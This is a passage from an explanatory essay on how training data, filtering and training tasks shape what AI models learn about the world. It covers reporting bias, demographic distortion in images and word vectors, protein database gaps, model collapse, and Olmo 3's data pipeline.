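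The objection has force against anyone who claims only that models capture the structure of reality. It is easier to answer if the claim names a specific relation. "These harbors are in this order along the coast" is a substantial claim, and a sailor could find it to be false. In the mathematical argument, the relation is how often two observations occur together compared with chance. A claim about that relation is also substantial, but it is about observations. Using it to infer where harbors are requires a reason to think that harbors mentioned together are also near each other, and this varies from case to case. It is roughly true of place names in Wikipedia, but it would fail for two distant ports that people often mention together because they have the same name.

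### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has tried to provide such a reason with the natural abstraction hypothesis. He proposes that the physical world has certain summaries that very different learners will find, and that many human concepts are among them. If he is right, it should be easier to understand what an AI system has learned, because some of its concepts would match ours.

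Wentworth and his collaborators define a natural latent by two conditions. The parts of a system must be approximately independent once the latent is known, and any one of the parts must be enough to work out the latent. For example, take 1,000 flips of a bent coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. Someone who knows the 70 percent figure learns nothing about the second 500 flips from the first 500, so the first condition holds. Either half is enough to estimate the figure, usually to within about four percentage points, so the second condition holds approximately. The temperature of a gas is similar. A thermometer in any corner of a room gives nearly the same reading, and someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing more about a molecule in one corner by observing a molecule in another.

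"Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies" proves that two learners who make the same predictions about the same parts can translate their natural latents into each other's terms, even if their internal models differ. This is more informative than a high similarity score because it identifies what the learners should agree on and why. It may also explain the results on vision and language. You can tell that a picture shows a car from many parts of the image and from almost any caption, but a caption reveals little about the car's exact angle. We would therefore expect vision and language models to agree on categories and disagree on angles, which is roughly what Koepke and colleagues found.

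Critics accept the theorem but doubt that it applies so widely. Its conditions are strict, and it is not clear that concepts such as "dog" or "honesty" meet them. The theorem also takes the division into parts as given, although physicists have to decide how finely to divide a gas before they can define its entropy. Critics also object that thermometers, cameras and human eyes all respond to the world at particular sizes and energies, and that a summary that is useful at one scale may not exist at another. For example, a single molecule has no temperature in the ordinary sense.

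Supporters can reply that the choice of scale doesn't make the summary less real. Someone can choose to study rooms instead of molecules, but that choice doesn't determine a room's temperature. This seems correct, but it makes convergence depend on what the learners can observe. In the harbor with the two clubs, a boat's color is a fact about the world and helps predict the next arrival, but a learner that receives only the microphone's recordings would have no reason to form the concept of a club.

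## How far does the record match the world?

A learner can form concepts only from the data it receives, and most of a language model's data exists because somebody chose to write it down. People breathe thousands of times a day and rarely write about it, while newspapers can cover a single murder for weeks. So even before a developer selects or filters anything, how often something appears in the record can be very different from how often it happens in the world.

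### What people leave out

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme named this gap reporting bias. They used phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" only 725,000 times. Writers mentioned people's eyes about 390 times as often as their spleens, and wrote "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time".

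For most events nobody knows the true frequency, but there are official figures for accidents. Dividing the number of mentions by the number of crashes gives a rough idea of how newsworthy each kind is:

| Vehicle | Crashes in the US in 2006 | Mentions in the web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

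The last column is approximate because the web text also covers crashes in other years and countries. But that can hardly explain why airplanes account for 23 percent of the mentions and 0.002 percent of the crashes.

Suppose an event of type i makes up a share w of all events and gets m mentions on average. For any two types, the ratio of their mentions in the record is then

r₁ / r₂ = (w₁ / w₂) × (m₁ / m₂)

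The record gives the true ratio only if people mention both types at the same rate. More text of the same kind improves the estimate of the left side but doesn't separate the two factors on the right. An ideal learner could therefore know exactly how often people write about plane crashes and still not know how often planes crash, unless some of the text contains accident statistics or other clues.

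Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons why mention rates differ. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that speakers try to be as informative as necessary and no more, so people mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two. People also write about what they care about. A report on a forest fire will count the homes destroyed but probably not the chipmunks killed. Selective coverage can lead to strange conclusions. Cyc, a large hand-built knowledge base, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it had entries only for famous people from that time.

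Text can still imply facts it doesn't state. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. A program that counts phrases would miss these implications, but a model that has learned how people talk might not. Researchers therefore have to test whether larger models overcome reporting bias.

### Larger models and unstated facts

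Many of the tests on text have used colors, since people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. One earlier study took its correct answers from word pairs in Wikipedia, but *The World of an Octopus* (2021) points out that these answers also suffer from reporting bias. It instead uses answers from people who were asked about the typical colors of objects. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues asked PaLM and GPT-3, then among the largest language models, about colors. Earlier studies had found that smaller models amplify reporting bias, but these results suggested that very large models can overcome some of it from text alone.

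Events are harder for models to learn. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), models correctly give impossible events a low probability, because almost nobody writes about them. The models have more trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones, because writers discuss unusual events at length and take ordinary ones for granted. Similarly, the paper notes that blind people's beliefs about the colors of animals reflect the incomplete information in what sighted people say.

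Captions also leave out a lot that is visible in the picture. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied LAION, about two billion captioned images from the web. They searched the captions for words about position, number, negation and time, and checked samples by hand. They estimated that only 0.1 percent of the captions described where one thing was in relation to another, while 3.2 percent contained the word "black".

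They then tested OpenCLIP, a family of models that learn from LAION to match images with captions. Each question offered several captions for a picture:

| Skill | OpenCLIP models trained on the English captions | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Position (left, right, on, under) | 26–31% | 25% |
| Negation | 12–13% | 25% |
| Before or after an event | 52–59% | 50% |
| Counting from 2 to 10 | 43–64% | 11% |

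Human annotators scored 100 percent on all four. The models did worse than chance on negation because they mostly ignored the word "not". Such a model rates "a car that is not red" as a good caption for a red car.

Kamath and colleagues compared 32 versions of OpenCLIP that differed in amount of training data and number of parameters. Scale didn't help with position or time, and it helped so little with negation that reaching human performance would take an unrealistic amount of computing. A version also trained on captions translated from other languages did worse on three of the four tests. The researchers take this as a sign that speakers of all languages leave out the same things.

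Asking people for the missing information did help. When annotators described 100 photographs under ordinary instructions, two captions contained a negation and two mentioned what came before or after. Those numbers rose to 52 and 44 when the instructions asked for these details. Asking for longer captions was not enough, because people mostly wrote more of what they would have written anyway.

The paper's title is too strong a claim about all models. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored about 97 percent on both position and time, though only 65 percent on negation. OpenAI has not published its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from better captions. But size can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen2-VL, a much smaller model with seven billion parameters, scored 98 percent on position. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a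 model trained only on ordinary web captions won't reliably learn what the captions omit, and that adding more of them is a very inefficient way to fix this.

### The ages of working women

The record can also misrepresent things that people show and describe all the time. This is hard to prove for most stereotypes, because there is no agreed measure of the facts. Age is an exception, since people have birth dates and the US government publishes statistics on the ages of workers. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) uses age to compare the internet with the workforce.

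According to census data, working women and men in the United States have had similar ages since 2009, and occupations with more women don't have younger workers on average. Researchers collected nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. These included the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbor". They hired 6,392 people to judge the gender of each face and place it in one of seven age groups. On average, the women appeared younger than the men by 0.37 of an age group on Google and by 0.71 on Wikipedia.

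Makeup and photo filters might make women look younger than they are. To rule this out, the researchers used photographs of celebrities with known birth dates. The women were younger than the men by 6.5 years on IMDb, 5.4 years in Google Images and 3.3 years on Wikipedia, so misjudged faces don't fully explain the age gap. But the film industry may favor younger women, in which case the pictures accurately reflect the ages of film stars and are misleading only as a guide to everyone else.

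The researchers matched 867 of their categories to census occupations. The government does not publish ages by gender for each occupation, so they compared averages for five broad industries, which is less precise. In sales, services and production, women were older than men in every census year the researchers examined, but men were older in Google's images. In management, men were older by a wider margin in the images than in any census year. Across industries, the correlation between the images and the census was only 0.13.

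An industry average for the images gives every occupation the same weight, so a rare job counts as much as a common one. This could cause some of the mismatch, but it is less likely to explain why the gap runs in the same direction in all five industries and on every platform.

The researchers found a similar pattern in text. They measured how close GPT-2 Large's representation of each social category was to sentences about men or women and about young or old people. In this OpenAI language model from 2019, categories closer to men also tended to be closer to old age, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other models gave similar results, including static word vectors of the kind that recovered the rough positions of cities.

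GPT-2's link between women and youth is a correlation across different categories, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", so it may partly reflect status. It doesn't show that the model represents a female doctor as younger than a male one. The same associations also predicted actual age patterns in the census to a statistically significant degree, so GPT-2 had learned something true about who is old and who is young. But it had also learned a link between women and youth that doesn't exist in the workforce as a whole.

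To test the effect within occupations, researchers had ChatGPT write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations in June 2024. For 34,560 of them, the prompt included a male or female name, matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. Applicants with female names were on average 1.6 years younger, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience than those with male names. When ChatGPT then scored the résumés, older applicants got higher scores, and this advantage was greater for men, although young women scored higher than young men.

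We can't tell from the résumés how much of this bias comes from unlabeled text, because ChatGPT was trained further after learning to predict text. In Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, Guilbeault says that human-generated data are the likely source, but that the exact origin is hard to identify because AI companies are secretive about their methods.

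The pictures also affect what people believe. In another experiment, 459 Americans estimated the average age of people in various occupations. Those who had just found a picture of a woman in the job guessed 1.75 years lower than a control group, and those who had found a picture of a man guessed 0.64 years higher. People with these beliefs go on to write articles and choose photographs, so an error in the record can lead to more of the same error.

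### When text matches the statistics

Other studies have found that text matches official statistics closely. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan examined static word vectors trained on 840 billion tokens from the web. For each of 50 occupations, they measured how much closer its vector was to words for women, such as "she", than to words for men. This score had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation reported by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. For first names that both men and women use, the correlation with census data was 0.84.

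The vectors also contained every prejudice the researchers tested for. Pleasant words were closer to names common among European Americans than to names common among African Americans, just as they were closer to flowers than to insects. The researchers needed labor statistics to tell which associations were accurate, because nothing in the vectors separates facts about employment from prejudices.

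The match is sometimes looser. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) compared 62 occupations with British employment figures and found a correlation of 0.57. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) found that vectors trained on Google News accounted for 46 percent of the variation in women's share of US occupations, a correlation of about 0.68.

Garg and colleagues also studied vectors trained on books and other texts from each decade between 1910 and 1990. As women entered more occupations, the vectors changed accordingly. A given score corresponded to about the same share of women in every decade. For example, a score of −0.05 corresponded to an occupation in which about 12 percent of workers were women. This makes the vectors useful for studying historical change, although nobody designed them for that.

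But the same study found that the vectors matched stereotypes more closely than they matched the workforce. On their own, ratings of how strongly people associate each occupation with men or women accounted for 66 percent of the variation in the vectors, and the census figures for 41 percent. When the researchers used both together, the ratings still helped to predict the vectors, but the census figures no longer made a significant difference. So the text seems to reflect what people believe about occupations, and to match the census largely because those beliefs are roughly right.

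English grammar may partly explain why text reflects women's share of an occupation so much more accurately than their ages. A writer who describes a particular nurse will soon need "he" or "she", whether or not the nurse's gender is interesting. In the formula for reporting bias, the mention rates for male and female nurses are then about equal, so the ratio in the text comes close to the true one, provided that writers don't prefer to write about one group. Writers don't have to mention age, and tend to do so when it seems remarkable or fits the story. Picture editors also choose faces for many reasons besides accuracy.

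A measure can also correlate highly with the truth without giving the right values. The gauge on the sinking pier gets the height of the sea wrong, but over a few weeks its readings correlate almost perfectly with the tides. Similarly, word vectors can rank occupations by their share of women in nearly the right order without giving the percentage for any of them. Researchers got the percentages by fitting a line to census data.

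The record therefore works well for comparing things that people mention at similar rates, or at different but stable rates that someone can correct for using outside figures. It also works well for measuring beliefs and habits of speech, which writers put into text most directly. It works poorly when people's reason for mentioning something depends on the quantity being measured, as with plane crashes, which are reported partly because they are rare.

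### Who writes the record

Mention rates also depend on who is writing. According to the survey firm W3Techs, about half of the websites whose language it could identify in 2025 were in English, although fewer than one in five people speak English. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated that 38 percent of people in Africa used the internet in 2024, compared with 91 percent in Europe. Even among English speakers, some groups write more than others. Guilbeault and colleagues cite studies showing that Reddit users and Wikipedia editors, whose sites are common sources of training text, are disproportionately male.

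Adding writers from more languages and regions would fill some of these gaps, such as the lack of any text about a particular village. Kamath and colleagues cite research in which people from different cultures described different features of the same picture, so a wider range of writers provides new information. But their own results with translated captions suggest that these writers would still leave out what nearly everyone considers too obvious to mention, such as the number of chairs in a photograph. To get those details, someone has to ask for them.

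### Proteins and the attention of biologists

These problems also affect measurements of nature. A sequencing machine records a protein's amino acids whether or not anyone finds them interesting, but people decide which organisms to sequence.

Arcadia Science's *The known protein universe is phylogenetically biased* (2024) measured how much of the known diversity in each of 77 phyla, the major branches of the tree of life, appears in the AlphaFold database, which contains predicted structures for 214 million proteins. The database covered 18 phyla completely and 34 partly, and had nothing from the other 25. The number of families in a phylum explained only 9 percent of the differences in coverage, and the paper suggests that much of the rest depends on what biologists have chosen to study. A separate database of protein structures contains mostly proteins from eukaryotes, the group that includes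 animals and plants, probably because of researchers' interest in human proteins.

The known tree is itself incomplete. The study had data on 26 phyla of bacteria, but more than 1,300 probably exist, and nobody has grown or described most of them.

This imbalance affects what models learn. Protein language models assign each sequence a probability, which designers often use as a sign of how well a protein will work. Ding and Steinhardt (2024) found in *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling* that the models systematically assign higher probabilities to proteins from certain species, across different types of protein. They trace this largely to the databases having more sequences from some species than from others. According to a summary by Valence Labs, species accounted for 26 to 69 percent of the variation in probability, depending on the model, after controlling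 for the type of protein.

Suppose a designer starts with an enzyme from a microbe that lives in hot springs and changes it step by step to raise the probability the model assigns it. The changes may make it more like the enzymes of well-studied species that live at moderate temperatures, and remove the features that let it survive heat. Ding and Steinhardt report that this bias toward well-studied species can be harmful when the goal is a heat-resistant protein. The model's probabilities can therefore be a poor guide to what works even if every sequence in the database is correct.

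*Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) found that the main direction in one model family's representations runs from well-modeled cellular proteins, through viral proteins, to random sequences. The models therefore represent viral proteins as partway to noise, even though they are real, working proteins. Larger models reduced the distance, but much more for some viral families than for others. A simple classifier could still use the representations to tell viral proteins from the rest, so the models had learned something about them.

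More varied sampling should help. Microsoft researchers built a collection of 3.34 billion protein sequences by combining existing databases with genetic material from soil, seawater and the gut, much of it from organisms whose whole genomes nobody can yet obtain. But it isn't obvious what a perfectly balanced collection would be, because knowing which proteins exist in nature doesn't tell us how often each should appear in a training set. A collection could give equal weight to every species, every individual organism or every protein molecule, and each choice would produce a different data distribution.

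### Text written by models

A growing part of the record comes from models. In October 2025, the marketing firm Graphite estimated that about half of new English-language articles on the web were mostly machine-written, and that the share had been fairly steady for about a year. Such estimates rely on detection software, which makes mistakes, and a count of articles doesn't measure how many people read them.

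Some researchers worry about model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models reflect the original data less and less accurately. For example, suppose one document in a thousand mentions a rare bird. A model learns this frequency perfectly and generates 1,000 new documents, which become the entire training set of the next model. The chance that none of them mentions the bird is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent. If none does, and the next model copies the frequencies in its training set, it will give the bird a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain can recover it. Real models usually give some probability to things they haven't seen, but rare items are still the most likely to be lost.

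Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When they kept 10 percent of the original text in each generation's training data, the models deteriorated much less.

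The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained successive generations of models, either replacing the old data with model-generated data each time or adding the generated data to it. The models got steadily worse when the old data was replaced, but not when it was kept. The web is closer to the second case, since old pages remain available and people continue to write new ones. These experiments show that a closed chain of models loses information, not that models trained on the web will collapse.

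Machine-written text can make the record less accurate even without collapse. If a thousand web pages repeat an error from the same model, they look like separate sources but provide only one source's evidence. Kamath and colleagues found machine-written errors in the training data of LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. GPT-4 wrote much of this data, with instructions to mention the number and position of objects. In an older collection of captions written by people, 10.8 percent of captions contained counting words, and 10.4 percent of all captions used them to count something in the picture. In the LLaVA data, 12.4 percent of examples contained counting words, but only 6.0 percent of all examples used them to count something that was there. Many of the others gave the wrong number, and some descriptions put an object on the left when it was on the right.

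## Which human choices remain when the labels are gone?

Developers discard most of the data they collect before they train a model. They decide which pages to collect, which to delete and how often to repeat the rest, and each decision changes the data distribution that the model learns to match. Few companies explain these decisions in detail, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, does. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the institute's researchers built the training set for the language model of the same name, so we can follow a single web page from the crawl to the model.

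### From a web page to tokens

Suppose a retired harbor pilot has a website about the tides in her town. One page contains advice about dangerous currents, a photograph, and a long table of water levels she measured herself.

The page first has to get into a crawl. Most of Olmo 3's text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly downloads a large part of the web and publishes the results. Its software finds new pages mainly by following links, so it may never reach a site that nobody links to, and it skips sites whose owners have blocked it. The Olmo team used 104 crawls dating up to 2024, with 252.6 billion documents in total.

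A program then extracts the text and discards the layout and the photograph. Open-source extraction programs also often corrupt or drop mathematics and code, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Next, the team uses simple rules to delete pages on listed spam and pornography sites, pages that are very short or very long, pages with too many symbols or too few letters, and pages that repeat themselves. A classifier predicts the language of each page, and the team keeps only the English ones. If the pilot writes in Welsh, her page is deleted. Even in English, it may be deleted because a long table of water levels contains few letters, while a page of opinions about the tides would have enough.

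Rules like these can remove a lot of technical material. Beam's developers applied a widely used set, the MassiveWeb filters, to the science, code and mathematics pages they had chosen for their own model. The rules would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the text in each category. The developers avoided this by picking out technical pages early and treating them separately.

The Olmo team then removed copies, which are common because the crawler revisits pages and websites copy from each other. Exact copies made up 67 percent of the remaining documents, and near copies made up 23 percent of what was left after that. The team kept only the most recent version in each group of near copies. It also cut long passages that occur on many pages, such as footers, but kept at least one copy of each.

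Removing copies can change what an ideal learner would predict, even if nobody checks whether the documents are true. Of the 100 documents about bats, 70 continue with "blind", which is false, and 30 with "sighted". If 60 of the 70 false documents are copies of one article, removing the duplicates leaves 11 false documents, and the optimal probability of "blind" falls from 0.70 to 11/41, or about 0.27. If 25 of the 30 true documents are copies of one article instead, six true documents remain, and the probability rises to 70/76, or about 0.92.

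The pilot's page now gets a quality score from a classifier, which the team trained on examples of good and bad text. The bad examples are a sample of ordinary web pages. The good ones come from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, from conversations between people and ChatGPT, and from collections of questions and answers written largely by AI models. A high score means that a page resembles a helpful answer. That is a reasonable thing to want in a chatbot's training data, but it is weak evidence that the page is accurate. Some labels also remain, because someone labeled whole collections of text as good or bad, and the classifier extended that judgment to billions of pages.

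Another classifier assigns each page to one of 24 topics. To decide how much of each topic to use, the team trained many small models on different mixtures, tested them, and calculated which mixture should do best. The tests measured how well a model predicts answers that people wrote or marked as correct, so labeled answers help determine the mixture too. The calculated mixture gave heavy weight to science, technology and software. When the team used a different set of tests, with more weight on mathematics or coding, it got a different mixture.

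Within each topic, pages with high quality scores can appear up to seven times, and those with the lowest scores don't appear at all. In one example, the bottom 40 percent drop out and the top 5 percent appear seven times. Since the final count seems to include repeated copies, at most about one in 80 of the original web documents gets into the training set:

| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
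| 104 crawls | 252.6 billion |
| After the simple rules and the language filter | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near copies | 9.8 billion |
| After cutting repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| After selection by topic and quality | at most 3.15 billion |

The team also adds text from other sources. Web pages make up 76 percent of the final mixture and scientific PDFs 14 percent. Programming code is 1.5 percent of the available text, but the team uses it about three times, which raises its share to 6.9 percent.

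Finally, a program divides the text into tokens. Olmo 3's vocabulary derives from one of OpenAI's, which splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits. If the pilot recorded a water level of 1450 millimeters, the model receives "145" and "0". As in the planetary orbit experiments, the model has to learn from the data which numbers are close together.

### Other uses of the same crawl

Other teams start from the same crawls and make different choices. Two popular collections, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, overlap because both are filtered versions of Common Crawl. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) removed copies across all its sources, which deleted 11.6 percent of the text, most of it from collections like these. *OPEN-1B* (2026) left the overlap between the two in place. The pilot's page could therefore count once for one model and twice for the other, regardless of what it says about tides.

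The effect of a processing step also varies by language. *FineWeb2* (2025) compared models trained on text with and without duplicates. Removing duplicates generally helped, but the benefit varied widely between languages and had no clear relation to how much text each language has online.

Some choices concern the legal status of the text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) admits only text that is in the public domain or openly licensed, then cleans it to keep what it calls "high-quality text under some notion of quality". *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, accepts any dataset published under an open license on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, regardless of how the publisher obtained or generated the text. This rule excluded many blogs, electronic texts and scanned books that the developers had collected themselves, though they later readmitted the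 readable part. They also limited machine translations. Even so, most of the Tamil in Latin letters in the training data came from machines, so a model trained this way learns partly how a program writes it and only partly how people do.

Many small teams rely on somebody else's filters. OPEN-1B's developers, for example, kept the existing quality filtering of the collections they used and added only three filters of their own. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) warns that when many systems build on one model, they all inherit its flaws. This also applies to models trained on the same dataset. Shared filters are another reason models might agree with each other without being right.

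### Whose pages the filters remove

Google built the C4 dataset from a 2019 web crawl and deleted every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and otherwise "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) found that this filter removed a disproportionate share of pages in African American English.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to estimate from wording which pages in C4 are in African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. They counted about 447,000 such pages in a version of C4 made without the word list and 281,000 in the version made with it. The list removed 37 percent of these pages, compared with about 8 percent of all pages.

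The classifier is a weak point in this comparison. Three native speakers read a sample of the pages it selected and found features of African American Language in fewer than half of them. The share was lowest, at 23 percent, among the pages the classifier was most confident about. Many of the pages without these features were lists of search terms or names of musicians. The 37 percent figure therefore partly reflects mentions of hip-hop artists rather than how people speak.

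Deleting the word list wouldn't make C4 represent the language accurately either. The annotators judged that the list had, as Google intended, removed many texts that were stereotyped or inappropriate for a language model to produce. They also thought that 51 percent of the texts in C4 with features of the language were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some of these were advertisements in which companies imitated Black speech.

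Deas and colleagues then tested 16 newer filters, including filters for language, toxicity and quality. Thirteen were more likely to remove texts in African American Language than texts in the English typical of white Americans. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions use Wikipedia as a model of good writing. Most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of everyday conversation than tweets or song lyrics, but few such transcripts are online.

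In the best-known audit of quality filters, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the kind of classifier that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, which favors pages resembling Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. They applied it to US high school newspapers and found that articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. The scores also did not correlate with the factual reliability of news sources. This second result matters more to whether a model reflects reality, because it means that a filter can select for educated prose without selecting for true statements.

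The audits of C4 and GPT-3 mostly describe older filters. Olmo 3's blocklist, for instance, contains web addresses, and its quality classifier was trained on different examples from GPT-3's. But the general problem remains. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filters they describe. The filters reduced harmful content but also made groups that face discrimination even less visible in the data.

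In a follow-up, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters on sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or origin. Among the roughly 73,000 sentences that at least one filter flagged, the word list used for C4 flagged 77 percent of those about transgender people and 49 percent of those about people described as cisgender. It flagged 61 percent of those about women, 47 percent of those about men, and 99 percent of those about Central Americans.

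The researchers calculated these percentages only among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they don't measure how many sentences about each group a filter would remove. If the word list is almost the only filter that flags sentences about Central Americans, its rate will be close to 100 percent even if it flags very few of them. Two student annotators would have kept 88.5 percent of the flagged sentences they read, which suggests that the filters often flag sentences they shouldn't. But the researchers had chosen the sample to include many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the error rate on ordinary pages is probably different.

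### What filtering does to a model

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 language models on differently selected data to measure how much a filter changes the finished model, which audits of the data don't show. The models had 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the exact numbers probably don't carry over to current models. But the study is still useful because few researchers can afford to train dozens of models just to compare filters.

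Longpre and colleagues tested a quality filter that Google had used for its own models. Deleting the 9 percent of C4 with the worst scores raised performance on question answering by an average of 2.5 percent. Even after they deleted 54 percent, the model did slightly better than one trained on all of C4, although it did 6.7 percent worse on questions about books. The filter rated academic and biomedical text as low in quality, but performance on questions in those fields improved the most with the lightest filtering.

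Deleting the 39 percent of training documents with the highest toxicity scores made the model produce less toxic text, but it also made the model worse at recognizing toxic text and at answering unrelated questions. A model trained on few insults apparently has trouble identifying them. In this case, getting the behavior developers want conflicted with accurately representing what people write.

The researchers caution that "toxic" and "quality" in their results only describe how an automated classifier scored a document. They write, "We do not have ground truth," which here would be the considered judgment of human readers.

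They also compared models trained on versions of C4 from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. After further training on a task, each model did best on test data from around the time of its original training set, and worse on both older and newer data. Performance fell by an average of about 0.4 points for each year of difference. A model from 2019 predictably lacks information about COVID-19, but the 2022 model also did worse than older ones on material from the Obama years. A recent crawl represents the past as people write about it now, so it isn't simply a better picture of the world.

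### Random errors and constant slants

Some developers have hoped that enough data would make careful selection unnecessary. In 2021, Chao Jia and colleagues at Google trained a model called ALIGN on more than a billion web images paired with their alt text, the short descriptions that web pages attach to images. They skipped the expensive filtering that earlier projects had used and argued that the dataset's size could make up for its noise. The model worked well, so they were at least partly right.

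More data reduces the effect of random errors, but not of errors that share a bias. If some web pages attach the wrong description to a picture of a dog, and the wrong descriptions have nothing in common, the correct ones will stand out as the collection grows.

Suppose one group of people writes 20 percent of all web pages, and a filter keeps 50 percent of their pages and 80 percent of everyone else's. The group's share of the filtered pages is then

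(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.10 / 0.74, or about 13.5 percent

Someone who estimates the group's share of the web from n randomly chosen filtered pages makes a random error of about √(0.135 × 0.865 / n). The slant, which is the difference between 20 and 13.5 percent, doesn't depend on n:

| Filtered pages in the sample | Typical random error | Slant |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 points | 6.5 points |
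| 10,000 | 0.34 points | 6.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.034 points | 6.5 points |

With 100 pages, an estimate of 13.5 percent is compatible with the true value of 20 percent. With 10,000 pages, the true value is 19 standard errors away, and someone who didn't know about the filter would confidently rule it out. Knowing the filter helps much more than having more pages. Dividing each group's share by the rate at which the filter keeps its pages, then rescaling the results to total 100 percent, recovers the original 20 percent.

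A filter meant to remove noise can add a slant. LAION-400M, a predecessor of the captioned image collection discussed earlier, contains about 414 million images. Its creators used CLIP to score how well each caption fitted its image, and deleted every pair that scored below 0.3. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, gave CLIP a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins with two captions they had written themselves. The caption describing her as an astronaut scored 0.28, and the one calling her "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" scored 0.31, so the filter would have kept only the false caption.

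The researchers chose this example to make a point, so it can't show how often such mistakes happen. They also found that several accurate captions in a demonstration by CLIP's own developers would have failed the test, so the threshold was unreliable. It slanted the whole collection only if its mistakes tend to follow stereotypes, as this one does. In that case, adding more images filtered the same way won't reduce the slant.

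Even very large training sets are samples, because they leave out nearly all speech and most of what people post on closed platforms. Rogers (2021), in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, quotes an anonymous reviewer who took the argument from scale further and called such training sets "the entire data universe". She replies that this would be true only if they contained everything people have ever said or written.

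Rogers accepts a more modest objection, which the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg had raised in a similar debate. For some purposes, a model should reflect how people really use language, including their prejudices. A researcher who wants to study the views of Reddit users shouldn't remove the racist comments. But the researcher has to know that the data come from Reddit users and shouldn't present the result as a model of people in general. "A decision to use a convenience sample is also a choice," Rogers writes. She asks developers to document their choices so that others can judge what a model represents.

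Skipping the filters doesn't give a neutral result either. In the raw files, a page that Common Crawl has downloaded 50 times gets 50 times the weight of an equally good page that it has downloaded once. Developers could instead give every distinct page or every author the same weight, but as with proteins, none of these choices is the natural one.

Some choices of training data are still better than others. Fifty copies of the same spam page contain no more information than one. A developer can also have good reasons to prefer physics textbooks to celebrity gossip, but those reasons depend on what the model is for, and collecting more data doesn't provide them.

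### What the training task tells a model to ignore

Even with a fixed training set, designers still have to choose a training task. In contrastive image models, the two views usually come from one photograph, which a program crops, mirrors, blurs or recolors at random. If f is the model and T is the set of changes the program can make, the goal is

f(t(x)) ≈ f(t′(x)) for every photograph x and all changes t and t′ in T

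When designers choose T, they choose which differences between pictures the model should ignore. This is often harmless, since a cat is still a cat in a darker picture, but color distinguishes a ripe tomato from an unripe one, and mirroring a chest X-ray moves the heart to the other side. In the harbor with the two boat clubs, random recoloring would make the colors that show which club a boat belongs to of little use for the training task, so the model might not encode them. That omission would come from the training task alone, since the camera recorded the colors and the training set contains them.

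In 2020, Ting Chen and colleagues at Google compared many sets of image changes for their training method, SimCLR. They judged each set by how well a simple classifier could use the resulting representations to name the objects in ImageNet photographs. That test requires labels, so here too, researchers used labels to design a training task that doesn't include them. Cropping and recoloring together worked much better than either alone. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colors, so without recoloring, the model could match them by color and learn little about the objects.

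In practice, models keep some of the information they are trained to ignore. Chen and colleagues added random rotations by multiples of 90 degrees to the changes a model was trained to ignore. A classifier using the model's final layer, where training compares the two views, identified the rotation 26 percent of the time, barely better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. A classifier using an earlier layer, which researchers normally use for other tasks, was right 68 percent of the time.

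Predicting text requires fewer decisions of this kind, but designers still decide how much earlier text a model can use. For most of its training, Olmo 3 could use about 8,000 tokens. In the orbit experiments, such a limit determined whether the model learned ellipses or forces.

### Social bias in image models without labels

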